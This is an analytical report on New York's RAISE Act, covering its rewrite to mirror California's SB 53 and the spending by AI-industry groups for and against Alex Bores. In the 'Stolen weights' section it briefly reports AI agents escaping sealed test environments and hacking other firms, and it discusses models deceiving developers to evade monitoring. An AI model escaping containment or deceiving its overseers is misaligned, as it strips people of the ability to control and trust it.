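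Some of the Facebook advertisements gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor's office. The aim was to fill Hochul's inbox, which is more realistic for $60,000 than changing public opinion in a state of about 20 million people. Transformer did not report how many letters viewers sent.

Most of this advertising also came early. Transformer published its figures in early October, and the Facebook figure stops two months before that. The San Francisco Public Press, citing Transformer, dated more than $100,000 of the network's digital advertising to the weeks before Hochul's December deadline, but that money had been spent by October. In the weeks when Hochul's office was preparing its rewrite, the only advertising about the bill itself with a known price was the AI Alliance's, which cost at most about $25,000. Think Big, the Democratic arm of Leading the Future, spent $118,350 on advertisements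 against Bores in a single week of December.

The AI Alliance's campaign drew attention mostly because of the group's members, which include Meta, IBM, Intel, Oracle, Uber and Hugging Face, but also New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Louisiana State, Notre Dame and the engineering schools of Yale and Penn. Hayden Field, who reported the story for The Verge, asked the universities whether they knew of the campaign. Northeastern replied but didn't comment before publication, and the others didn't respond.

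The headline on Field's article called universities "part of the push" against the bill, which went further than her evidence. She didn't report that any university had paid for or approved the advertisements, and she described their part in the campaign as inadvertent. But in its June letter to the legislative leaders, the AI Alliance said it represented "academic experts" along with companies and non-profits, a claim that would have been harder to make without universities among its members. The bill exempted accredited universities doing academic research, so they had less at stake than the companies.

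Field also listed ties between some of these universities and AI companies. Anthropic, for example, gives 50,000 students and staff at Northeastern access to Claude, and OpenAI funded a journalism ethics project at New York University. These ties explain little here, because neither company is among the AI Alliance members she named.

The American Innovators Network also texted New Yorkers urging them to oppose the bill, according to David Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect. Gounardes also said that texts went out, complaining to the San Francisco Public Press that outside groups had paid for messages claiming, in his joking description, that the RAISE Act would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate". Neither said how many texts were sent or how much they cost.

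### Fundraising for Hochul

Hochul was raising money for her 2026 re-election while the bill waited for her, and people on both sides of it helped her.

The supporters' event is better documented. On 3 October 2025, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser for the governor at a Manhattan restaurant, with well-known AI experts and software engineers among the guests. It raised nearly $250,000, according to New York Times reporting relayed by the San Francisco Public Press. The American Innovators Network had agreed to pay its lobbying firms about the same amount.

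Hochul also travelled to San Francisco to raise money with the help of Ron Conway and Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, according to the same article. Conway was by then backing Leading the Future. Dayen also reported on 11 December that Conway and Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Neither article gives the amount raised.

The only published total is for money from the bill's supporters, and Hochul still replaced their text. This weakens the idea that she sold the bill to the highest bidder, although the San Francisco trip may have raised far more. The supporters' money may also have had some effect, since she could have vetoed the bill outright.

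Kristin Devoe, Hochul's spokesperson, denied any connection. "Campaign donations have no impact on government decisions," she told Issie Lapowsky for the Transformer article *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* (2025). Devoe said that Hochul judged every bill on its merits. The fundraisers took place while Hochul was deciding, but this doesn't show whether they influenced her, because the same would be true of many other bills that she left until December.

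Hochul's delay was normal for a disputed bill and would probably have been just as long without any fundraisers. Unnamed sources suggested to Dayen that she let the bill sit so that she could raise as much money as possible from both sides, which may be true.

The San Francisco Public Press wrote that Leading the Future itself donated to Hochul's campaign, but gave no amount, date or source. Dayen and Lapowsky both wrote about the super PAC and about Hochul's fundraising, and neither mentioned such a donation. The Public Press passage also confuses Leading the Future with the American Innovators Network, so the donation claim may be another mistake, perhaps a confusion with Conway's fundraising.

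### The super PAC as a warning

Aside from donations, Hochul could also have been influenced by the fear that a well-funded group would spend against her. Bores told Rolling Stone, in a remark Fox News repeated, that he saw the campaign against him as "a message to the governor". A person who had seen Hochul's proposed changes told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Lapowsky pointed out that the advertisements against Bores began many months before the primary, which suggested that they might also have been aimed at Hochul's decision.

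These are guesses, as the second speaker acknowledged. Bores was a candidate under attack, and it helped him to present the attack as larger than his own race. The advertisements came too late to explain much, since they began in the same week that Hochul sent lawmakers her replacement text, on Tuesday 9 December. Leading the Future had named Bores as its target three weeks earlier, early enough for her office to take notice, but no one has published evidence that it did.

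### What the records leave out

Figures for some of the opponents' spending haven't been published. The American Innovators Network advertised on X, which doesn't publish what advertisers spend, and text messages don't appear in any advertising archive.

In principle, some of this money should appear in lobbying reports. *Three Legal Considerations for Grassroots Grasstops and Public Affairs Campaigns*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, warns that in New York a letter-writing campaign or rally meant to influence legislation may count as lobbying that clients have to register and report. It also lists text messages and digital advertisements among the tactics used in such campaigns. But even if the network reported its texts, their cost would probably be part of a larger total.

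New York's lobbying reports list the bills that a client lobbied on but don't divide the money among them. The American Innovators Network fought several AI bills at once, so its $250,000 in contracts wasn't all spent on the RAISE Act. Alphabet and Meta have many other interests in Albany, so even an exact lobbying total for either company would include work on those.

Some of the spending also goes through trade associations, which pay for lobbying largely out of members' dues, so a company can help fund a campaign without the spending appearing under its own name. The Software & Information Industry Association and the Business Software Alliance were among the signers of the May joint letter, which is also on the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* page.

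The largest gap in the public record is what was said in the private talks. Lobbyists for AI companies were urging Hochul to drop the ban on releasing models that carried an unreasonable risk, and her proposal dropped it, according to WRVO's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York's AI bill* (2025). WRVO, a public radio station, relied on three people who would not give their names because the negotiations were ongoing. Hochul's spokespeople would not discuss the details.

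In public, Samuels called California's law, SB 53, workable and said that New York should copy it. But Lapowsky's unnamed sources said that in talks with lawmakers, Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and that Hochul's proposal went further than the group had asked. Tech:NYC declined to comment. The sources plainly disliked the rewrite (one complained that it "let China off the hook"), but they had no obvious reason to make Tech:NYC, its main local beneficiary, look moderate. If they were right, Hochul's office didn't simply adopt Tech:NYC's requests, and other companies or her own staff may have pushed for the full Californian text.

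Bores and Gounardes took part in the talks over the chapter amendment. Gounardes later told the San Francisco Public Press that he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations, and that Hochul's office had insisted on following California despite the sponsors' attempts to change its mind. He didn't claim to know whether the pressure on him had caused the office to take that position.

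## How the bill's text changed before and after signature

The negotiations were private, but their results are public because New York publishes every version of a bill. The New York State Senate still publishes the bill that Bores introduced in March 2025 and the June bill. The amended act is the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

Hochul's office never published the proposal it sent to lawmakers on 9 December 2025, so its contents are known from press reports. Lapowsky spoke to two people who had read it. Bloomberg's reporters saw the document on 11 December, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025). City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) described it after the signing. The accounts agree that it closely followed California's SB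 53, so its contents are fairly well established, even though Lapowsky's sources were anonymous.

| | March 2025 bill | June bill | Hochul's December proposal | Amended act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the main duties | Companies that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Same, but counting only final training runs | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as the proposal; other frontier developers have a few light duties |
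| Ban on risky releases | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| What triggers an incident report | Evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | Same, or known critical harm | Harm that has already happened | Mostly harm that has already happened |
| Deadline for the report | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Distilled models | All those made from a frontier model | Those costing over $5 million | Not covered | Not covered as such |
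| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | None reported | No |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of total computing cost | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Who oversees developers | Attorney general | Attorney general and homeland security division | No new office reported | New office in the Department of Financial Services, plus the attorney general |
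| Start date | 90th day after becoming law | 90th day after becoming law | Not reported | 1 January 2027 |

### What went before the vote

When Bores introduced the bill, he wrote a memo listing four things AI companies should do: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the third-party review and the employee protection were gone from the bill by June.

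Bores said the employee section was dropped because New York's labour law already covered most or all of the same conduct. MultiState didn't report a reason for dropping the audits. The trade groups and investors had attacked the audits in May. California's legislators cut audits from SB 53 that summer, although the state's AI policy working group had recommended them.

Some smaller cuts attracted less attention. The March bill required a company to write a safety protocol before it trained the model that would make it a large developer. The June bill dropped this rule, so such a company's duties began only when it was about to use or release the finished model. The June bill also dropped a requirement that courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to escape liability. Under the March bill, a crime committed by a model counted towards critical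 harm if the model had acted with "limited" human intervention. The June bill changed this to "no meaningful" human intervention, which is harder to prove.

These changes helped developers and came before Leading the Future existed. The letters in May mainly targeted the audits and the rules on liability for other people's misuse, so they may well have had some effect. But sponsors also routinely trim bills before a vote, and Bores had been showing drafts to companies since 2024. Either way, the industry made some of its gains on the RAISE Act in the legislature, six months before Hochul proposed any changes.

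### Ten days in December

Hochul proposed replacing the entire June bill with the text of California's SB 53, with minimal changes. She had until 20 December to sign or veto. One of Lapowsky's sources summed up the message as "Take it or leave it", and MultiState wrote that the governor had reportedly threatened a veto if lawmakers refused the California text. According to City & State, the two sides seemed at first to be at a stalemate.

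They settled within ten days, and the final text is stricter than the proposal in several places.

- **Deadline.** A company has 72 hours to report an incident, where the proposal allowed 15 days. The clock starts once the company has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. Under the proposal, it would have started only when the company was certain.
- **Safety plans.** A company must describe "in detail" how it handles each risk. The proposal asked how the company would "approach" them.
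- **Oversight.** A new office in the Department of Financial Services runs the law and can write rules, including additional reporting requirements. Large frontier developers pay for it, a charge that MultiState found neither in the earlier versions nor in California's law.
- **Repeat fines.** The maximum rises to $3 million after a first violation. Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

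The change from "approach" to "handle" matters a little because the amended act lets the attorney general fine a large company for breaking its own plan. A company that has described only its general approach has made few promises that anyone could show it had broken.

The sponsors didn't get back the ban on risky releases, the test based on computing costs or the clause on distilled models. Other cuts got less notice. The June bill's rules on detailed test records are gone, as is the attorney general's right to ask for a fuller copy of the safety protocol. The enforcement section no longer mentions injunctions, only fines.

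With the ban gone, the law relies on each company's own rules. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a safety plan with thresholds for dangerous capabilities and an account of how the company decides whether to release a model. Releasing a model above a certain risk level breaks the law only if the company has committed in its framework never to do so. The company can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days.

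MultiState was slightly inaccurate when it wrote that the law only requires a company to submit a report assessing a model's catastrophic risk. The company's framework is also legally binding, although the company decides how strict to make it.

The amended act goes further than the June bill on some points. It lowered the threshold for mass casualties from 100 people to more than 50. It also dropped the June bill's cost test, so any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations has some duties, whatever the training cost. The act will therefore cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. Large frontier developers must also send the office, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

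In her signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine reprinted, Hochul described the changes as "certain clarifications", although the replacement is more than twice as long as the June bill. The San Francisco Public Press estimates that about 95% of the provisions taken from SB 53 match California's wording. Hochul also promised in the memo that developers could describe the limits of their knowledge when reporting an incident with a model that an outsider had modified. The amended act has no clause on this, though it doesn't stop a company from explaining those limits in its report.

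Some published summaries are wrong about which provisions survived. Davis Wright Tremaine listed a yearly independent audit among the requirements, though it was removed before the June vote. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026) listed whistleblower protections as preserved, but New York's law, unlike California's, has none.

### Three cases

#### A developer with no revenue

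Under the June bill, a company that had never sold anything would have counted as a large developer if it had spent $300 million on the final training run of one very large model. It would have had all of the bill's duties, including the ban on risky releases.

Under the amended act, the company is a frontier developer but not a large one, because its revenue is below $500 million. When it releases a model, it must publish its web address and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Most companies would put all of this on a product page anyway. The company must also report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

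However, the act lets the attorney general fine only large frontier developers. Law firms such as Davis Polk described her enforcement powers the same way. The company with no revenue therefore has a few legal duties but faces no fine under the act for ignoring them.

The revenue of affiliates counts, so a laboratory controlled by a large corporation would probably not escape this way. Nor would today's leading developers, which already earn billions. MultiState concluded that both tests cover the most advanced developers, and for now that seems right. But newcomers that raise enormous sums from investors before they have a product would be exempt until the calendar year after their revenue passes $500 million.

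Lapowsky explained that legislators included distilled models so that the law would reach companies such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The June bill might not have reached them, because its duties still depended on the $100 million total.

#### Stolen weights and nobody hurt

The June bill, as the New York State Senate printed it, would have required a developer to report a theft of model weights to the attorney general and the homeland security division within 72 hours if the theft provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. If hackers copied the weights of a model that can give expert help with biological weapons, the theft would surely have met that test, even if nobody had yet used the copy.

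Under the amended act, a theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a developer doesn't have to report a theft that has hurt no one. If someone uses the stolen copy to make a weapon six months later and people are hurt, the 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer learns of the injuries. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger doesn't require an earlier report, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

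Billy Richling, Gounardes's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors had written the June version to close this loophole, which they had seen in California's law. The Public Press overstated the original requirement by calling it unconditional, since the June bill still required evidence of increased risk. But that evidence would have been easy to find in any theft worth worrying about.

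The new office might be able to fix part of this, since it can consider additional reporting requirements. A company whose framework promises to report thefts would also have to keep that promise.

The same change affects a kind of incident that became familiar in 2026, when AI agents at several companies escaped from supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other firms (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Under the June bill, such an escape could have counted as a model acting without a user's request or as a critical failure of the developer's controls. Under the amended act, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

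A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Both Lapowsky and the Public Press missed or misdescribed this one exception when they wrote that companies would report only after harm. The rule doesn't cover deception in a test designed to provoke it, or an agent that breaks out without deceiving its developer.

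#### A first violation

A company with just over $500 million in yearly revenue that publishes no framework would pay at most $1 million for a first violation, or about 18 hours of its revenue. The June bill's maximum of $10 million would have been about a week's revenue. Both maximums are small for the largest developers.

For a first violation, a company with no revenue and $300 million in computing costs would have faced a maximum penalty of $15 million under the March bill and $10 million under the June bill, but it would face no penalty under the amended act.

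The amended act sets a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for a large frontier developer that operates in New York without registering. A company that did so for a year would owe $365,000 plus its unpaid share of the office's costs.

### What the industry got

The industry's largest gain was the removal of the release ban and its "unreasonable risk" standard. NetChoice had called that standard too vague, and the amended act mostly avoids requiring courts to decide what is reasonable. Reason Foundation had objected that the same phrase would give the attorney general too much discretion. Tech:NYC wanted New York to follow California, and the state largely did.

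Developers of open models also benefited, although less visibly. The amended act drops the June bill's tests for dangerous modifications. It also excludes harm from information already publicly available in similar form, and harm from a model used with other software if the model itself didn't materially contribute.

The governor did not veto the bill, as some opponents had asked. The final text also differed from California's law, because it kept the 72-hour deadline and added a requirement for detail and an office with power to write rules. The office could turn out to be the most important addition, because it can add reporting duties without another vote in the legislature. How much it adds will depend on who runs it and who is governor.

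The 72-hour deadline is less of a burden on the industry than it seems. In the June version, it applied to warning signs, when a company might still have been working out what had happened. In the amended act, it applies mostly to events that have already injured someone, and a company that knows its model has injured people would probably contact the authorities within three days anyway.

Hochul's opening proposal also went further than Tech:NYC had asked, if Lapowsky's sources were right. Nobody has reported which parts of the RAISE Act the group preferred, so it isn't clear whether the final deal's concessions brought the law closer to what the group wanted.

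### Why Hochul rewrote the bill

President Trump signed his executive order on 11 December, two days after lawmakers received Hochul's text, so the order itself can't have prompted her proposal, but the prospect of it might have. Trump had announced that week that he would sign an order to establish "One Rulebook" for AI, and some people were already suggesting California's SB 53 as the basis for a national standard. A New York law identical to California's would have been harder to attack as one of the "50 discordant" state standards criticized in the order.

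The final text shows no sign that the order worried Hochul. After Trump signed it, she accepted changes that moved New York's law further from California's. She also presented her signing of the bill as a rebuke to Washington, writing on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI".

The first advertisement against Bores appeared in the same week as the proposal, probably too late to have prompted it. Hochul then made concessions to Bores and Gounardes while the campaign against Bores was under way, which would be odd if the advertisement had frightened her.

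A more general fear of the super PAC is harder to rule out as a motive, because Leading the Future had named Bores as its target three weeks before the proposal. But the only direct support for this is the "gut reaction" of Lapowsky's anonymous source, who had read the proposal but may not have known why the governor's office wrote it.

Lobbying fits the order of events better. Technology groups had been pressing Hochul since June, and the release ban was among the provisions they objected to. Bloomberg Government reported that the proposal would remove key provisions the industry opposed.

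This is weaker evidence than it looks because Hochul's office copied California's SB 53 almost word for word. Anything missing from SB 53 therefore disappeared from the RAISE Act, whether or not a lobbyist in Albany had mentioned it. If lobbyists had shaped the New York text clause by clause, one would expect provisions more favorable to developers than California's, but there are few. New York's law starts a year later and has no whistleblower section, but the sponsors had already removed that section before the June vote.

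California's SB 53 best explains the text. It became available on 29 September, and *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Hochul's public statement that she wanted "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". That goal gave her a good reason to copy California's law. It doesn't fully explain why her opening proposal copied the whole law, since she could have used California's definitions and kept the release ban.

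But the California explanation and the lobbying explanation overlap. Tech:NYC was lobbying for the text of California's SB 53, which had itself been shaped by lobbying in Sacramento. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the bill's main sponsor, Scott Wiener, softened it after industry lobbyists complained about early drafts. Late amendments cut the fines, narrowed the whistleblower protections, relaxed the reporting rules and removed the audits. The rule on stolen weights came from the same round of changes. So Hochul could have adopted changes that resulted from industry pressure in California without responding to any pressure in New York.

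Even in California the link isn't fully documented. The Public Press asked Wiener for records of his contacts with the industry and got no reply, and legislative officials refused to release them, citing an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence.

The most likely explanation is that Hochul wanted New York's law to match California's, partly for the reasons she gave, and that the companies' support for that option made it the easy choice. She had also found the June bill too vague, and she rewrites many bills, so she would probably have made some changes even if nobody had lobbied. It is much less certain whether the release ban would have survived in that case, because it was the part companies most wanted removed and the most obvious difference from California's law.

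The published evidence clearly shows what the proposal contained but is too limited to establish why Hochul's office chose it. Emails or early drafts from her office might show more.

### How the two sides judged the result

The sponsors claimed a win. Gounardes told City & State that technology and venture capital were trying to write their own safety laws, but "we fought back" and New York had passed "the strongest law in the country". Bores said they had moved the law beyond SB 53 and shown that it was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

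Gounardes sounded less triumphant in January, when he told the San Francisco Public Press that he was happy with where the talks had ended but "not satisfied that this is the end of the conversation". He planned to come back and try to fix the parts copied from California.

The Public Press judged the outcome much more harshly. It said the rewrite turned a law meant to prevent disasters into one that documents them, and it found the two states' laws almost the same in effect. Before the final deal, one of Lapowsky's sources had said there was little difference between signing Hochul's version and vetoing the bill, because the largest developers already had to follow SB 53 and a second copy would mainly let New York's attorney general punish them too.

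The sponsors compared the amended act with California's law or with the veto they might have got, while the critics compared it with the June bill. Compared with California's law, New York's has a shorter deadline, higher fines for repeat offenders, a registration system and an office that can write rules, but it lacks California's whistleblower protections. California was the only other state with such a law, so calling New York's "the strongest law in the country" ranks it against only one other. The comparison with the June bill supports the critics, because the amended act kept the duty to publish a plan but dropped the duty to hold back a dangerous model and replaced most of the early warnings with reports after the fact.

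The Public Press went too far in treating the two states' laws as nearly interchangeable, because the rule-making power could matter a great deal. Lapowsky's source compared the December proposal to a veto, but the law that followed was stronger, so the comparison doesn't fully apply to it.

### Whether the June bill was ever in force

The June bill was the enacted law from December until the amendment replaced it, and it was due to take effect on 19 March 2026. *New York's RAISE Act*, an alert republished on Mondaq, noted that the law "as literally enacted" still used the old test based on computing costs.

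The legislature meant to replace it before then. The Senate passed the amendment on 28 January by 58 votes to 1, according to AI Law Wiki. Early in March, before the Assembly voted, Richling told the Public Press that if the amendment wasn't finished by the 19th, "we are not doing our jobs correctly", referring to the whole legislature. The Assembly passed it eight days before the deadline, but the bill didn't reach Hochul until 20 March, a day late, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

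The new start date took effect only when Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, and the amendment has no clause that backdates it. On a literal reading, the June bill, including its ban on risky releases, was therefore in force for the eight days before the signing.

This probably had no practical effect. Everyone involved knew that the replacement had passed both houses, and the attorney general is not known to have enforced the old text. A court asked to fine a company for its conduct that week would have had to decide what the legislature intended, and the legislature had voted for the new date before the old one arrived. But the episode shows how much a chapter amendment depends on the governor and the legislature acting on time.

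### Preparations for January 2027

The new office is called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. On 21 September 2026 Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California. He is the deputy director and will oversee the law's rollout, according to Spangler. Bores, who had lost his primary three months earlier, joined Hochul at the announcement, along with Gounardes and the attorney general, Letitia James.

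Hochul said that day that the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" to shut a system down. The amended act doesn't require one. It lets DIGIT write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting and publication requirements, so requiring a kill switch would probably take a new law.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. On 17 November, James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in James's office, will lead the unit. James said it was hiring, and DIGIT was also still recruiting six weeks before the law's start date.

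State guidance already sets quarterly deadlines for summaries of risks from internal use, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT's first annual report on safety incidents isn't due until 1 January 2028, and it will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. The incident reports are exempt from New York's freedom of information law. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to judge how well the reporting system works, even after it has run for a year.

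On 15 May 2026, Gounardes introduced a bill to restore part of what he lost in December. It would make DIGIT set minimum standards for developers' frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", according to the New York State Senate's summary. Companies would no longer decide alone how strict their frameworks should be. The bill brings back the word "unreasonable", which opponents had attacked in the June bill. Legilist's *S 10456* (2026) shows that the bill was still in committee at its latest recorded action.

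The federal challenge also remains possible. Trump's order announced a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and when Spangler asked the White House about New York's law in September, an official replied that the most restrictive states "should not dictate national AI policy". Under the amended act, DIGIT may let companies meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least substantially equivalent to New York's.

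## Who spent money for and against Bores

Outside groups spent more than $39 million on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, according to Gothamist, a local news site that drew on Federal Election Commission records. They spent about $19 million supporting Bores, more than twice the roughly $8 million they spent against him, and close to $10 million supporting Micah Lasher. The AI industry targeted Bores, but much of the money supporting him also came from the industry.

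### The donors to Leading the Future

Leading the Future collected donations and passed money to Think Big, which paid for the advertising. Leading the Future spent nothing on the race directly. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists the donors for 15 August to 31 December 2025. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page from a project that tracks political spending, lists the donations of February 2026.

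| Date | Donor | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 August 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz (half each from its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz) | $25 million |
| 22 August 2025 | Perplexity | $100,000 |
| 12 September 2025 | Greg Brockman | $12.5 million |
| 12 September 2025 | Anna Brockman, his wife | $12.5 million |
| 11 February 2026 | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz (half each) | $25 million |

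Four people therefore gave all but $100,000 of the $75.1 million.

Leading the Future has claimed much more than that, announcing in April that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The remaining $65 million or so could be pledges, or money that went to state committees or to Build American AI, the network's non-profit. The super PAC also named Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale as a main donor in 2025, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. But the gifts listed in its report for that year add up to exactly the $50.1 million it received in contributions, so he can't have given to that committee in 2025.

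### How the spending against Bores grew

Leading the Future gave Think Big $5 million on 15 December 2025 and another $5 million on 24 February 2026, according to Transformer. It gave another $10 million between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Its contributions to Think Big had reached $24.5 million by October, and the money also paid for advertising in other races.

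Think Big's only other large donor was Ron Conway, who had signed the venture investors' letter about the RAISE Act. He gave $500,000 on 21 October 2025. Think Big started spending against Bores in the second week of December, days before the first transfer from Leading the Future, so Conway's money probably paid for the first advertisement.

Think Big's notices to the FEC carry a running total that restarts every January, so the table adds the December spending to the totals in the *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) and a later notice. The May figure is from a complaint that Campaign Legal Center (2026), a campaign finance non-profit, filed with the FEC.

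| Date | Total spent against Bores | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second week of December 2025 | $118,350 | Transformer |
| January 2026 | About $445,000 | City & State |
| 13 February | About $1.3 million | Think Big |
| Early May | Over $2.4 million | Campaign Legal Center |
| 4 June | $4.17 million | Transformer |
| 8 June | About $6.6 million | Think Big |
| Final total | $8.16 million | Transformer |

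Think Big spent almost half of its anti-Bores money in the 19 days before the vote. The jump of more than $2 million between 4 and 8 June is probably slightly overstated, because the tracker may not have included the newest notices.

Leading the Future had reportedly pledged at least $10 million against Bores, but it appears to have spent about $1.8 million less than that. It may have planned to spend more if the race required it, or named a round figure to make an impression.

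Bores was also the only candidate the network spent money to oppose, according to Citation Needed's figures. Its other spending in federal races supported candidates.

### The groups supporting Bores

Most of the money for Bores came through the Public First network, which is structured like Leading the Future. Public First Action, a non-profit that doesn't have to disclose its donors, is at the top, with three super PACs below it. The two relevant here are Public First, which raises money and passes it on, and Jobs and Democracy PAC, which spends it on Democratic races. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Citation Needed.

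Anthropic announced that it gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Scripps News later reported that the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Scripps called the group a super PAC, but Axios describes it as a non-profit with three super PACs attached.

Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.74 million by the end of September, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Of this, $15.4 million came from Public First Action and $4.05 million from the Public First super PAC. Its smaller donors included Jan Leike of Anthropic, who gave $100,000, and an employee of Meta's superintelligence lab, who gave $50,000.

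The super PAC's donors are easier to trace. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that the group raised $3.41 million from April to June, more than 90% of it from Anthropic staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million on 4 May. An engineer at Google DeepMind gave $250,000, and an OpenAI employee gave $5,000.

The timing suggests that some of these donors were thinking of the New York primary. From 8 to 11 June, four Anthropic employees and the DeepMind engineer gave a total of about $2.4 million. On 12 June, eleven days before the vote, Public First sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC. That committee was also active in other races, so the filings don't prove that all of this money went to help Bores.

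Three smaller committees also supported Bores:

- **You Can Push Back** had spent $1.90 million by 4 June. It appears to be the committee linked to Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, in an unofficial copy of a Verge article, *Ai super pacs alex bores new york 12th district*.
- **Dream NYC** had spent $581,549 by the same date. Transformer classes it as "pro-safety", along with You Can Push Back and Jobs and Democracy PAC.
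- **Guardrails Alliance** registered in May and had raised $5 million by mid-June, according to Wimbish (2026), in *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC*. Its funders included the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors, the Working Families Party and current and former tech workers. It spent $250,000 on its first advertisements, which began five days before the primary.

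By 4 June, supporters had spent $5.50 million for Bores and Think Big had spent $4.17 million against him. By primary day, the supporters' total was between $19 million and $20 million. They spent roughly 70% of that in the last 19 days, an even later surge than Think Big's.

AI company employees also gave directly to Bores's campaign. Transformer counted 56 contributions from Anthropic employees, worth $186,000, by 4 June. Google employees gave $73,800. Brockman's staff at OpenAI gave $57,500, while he was paying to defeat Bores.

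### Bloomberg's money for Lasher

Stand for New York PAC had received $10 million by 3 June, all of it from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). Newser's *Bloomberg Plans to Dump Major Money in Key NYC House Race* (2026) reported that he planned to give about half as much, but he gave a second $5 million on 14 May. By 10 June the committee had spent about $8.5 million on advertising and mail for Lasher, according to its notice to the FEC (Stand for New York PAC, 2026).

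Lasher had worked for Bloomberg, the former mayor. Bloomberg's stated reason for backing him concerned the kind of representative New Yorkers needed at that moment and didn't mention AI regulation. The group should not be counted as part of the AI industry's campaign, although its money also worked against Bores. Outside spending in support of Lasher exceeded what Think Big spent attacking Bores, his main rival.

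### Why the published totals differ

News reports gave several totals for the race, mostly because they counted different groups.

| Published total | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| $26 million | Probably advertising by AI groups only |
| $27 million, or more exactly $27.41 million | Reported spending by AI groups for and against Bores |
| $30 million | Probably the same groups, rounded up or with a higher estimate for Bores's side |
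| Over $39 million | All outside groups, including Bloomberg's |

The $27.41 million figure is the sum of $19.26 million spent for Bores and $8.15 million spent against him. Rogelberg (2026) used the rounded total in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

Advertising totals are usually lower than totals from filings because they leave out spending on things like mail and text messages, which would explain the $26 million. The $30 million is close to the sum of Think Big's $8.16 million and the $21 million that Leading the Future said its opponents had spent. Both explanations are inferences from the arithmetic.

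The AI groups' $27.4 million and Bloomberg's $10 million add up to about $37 million, about $2 million less than Gothamist's total. An unofficial campaign-finance dashboard's page on *Micah Charles Lasher* lists about $2 million spent against Lasher by a group called Nuestro PAC. That would account for the difference, but the dashboard is a weak source.

Estimates of what Anthropic's side spent also differ. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put the Public First network's spending at roughly $13 million, while Rogelberg gave $19 million for all the "pro-safety" super PACs. Both figures could be right if You Can Push Back and Dream NYC spent a total of about $6 million. On the morning of the vote, Janssen (2026) still gave a lower figure of $10 million for the Public First side in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*.

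In a statement to Janssen, Leading the Future put the other side's spending at $21 million "across 5 dark-money super PACs". Four are easy to identify: Jobs and Democracy, You Can Push Back, Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance. The fifth might be Nuestro PAC, if Leading the Future counted spending against Lasher as help for Bores. Adding $2 million to the $19.26 million would also total about $21 million.

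### The donors' interests and reasons

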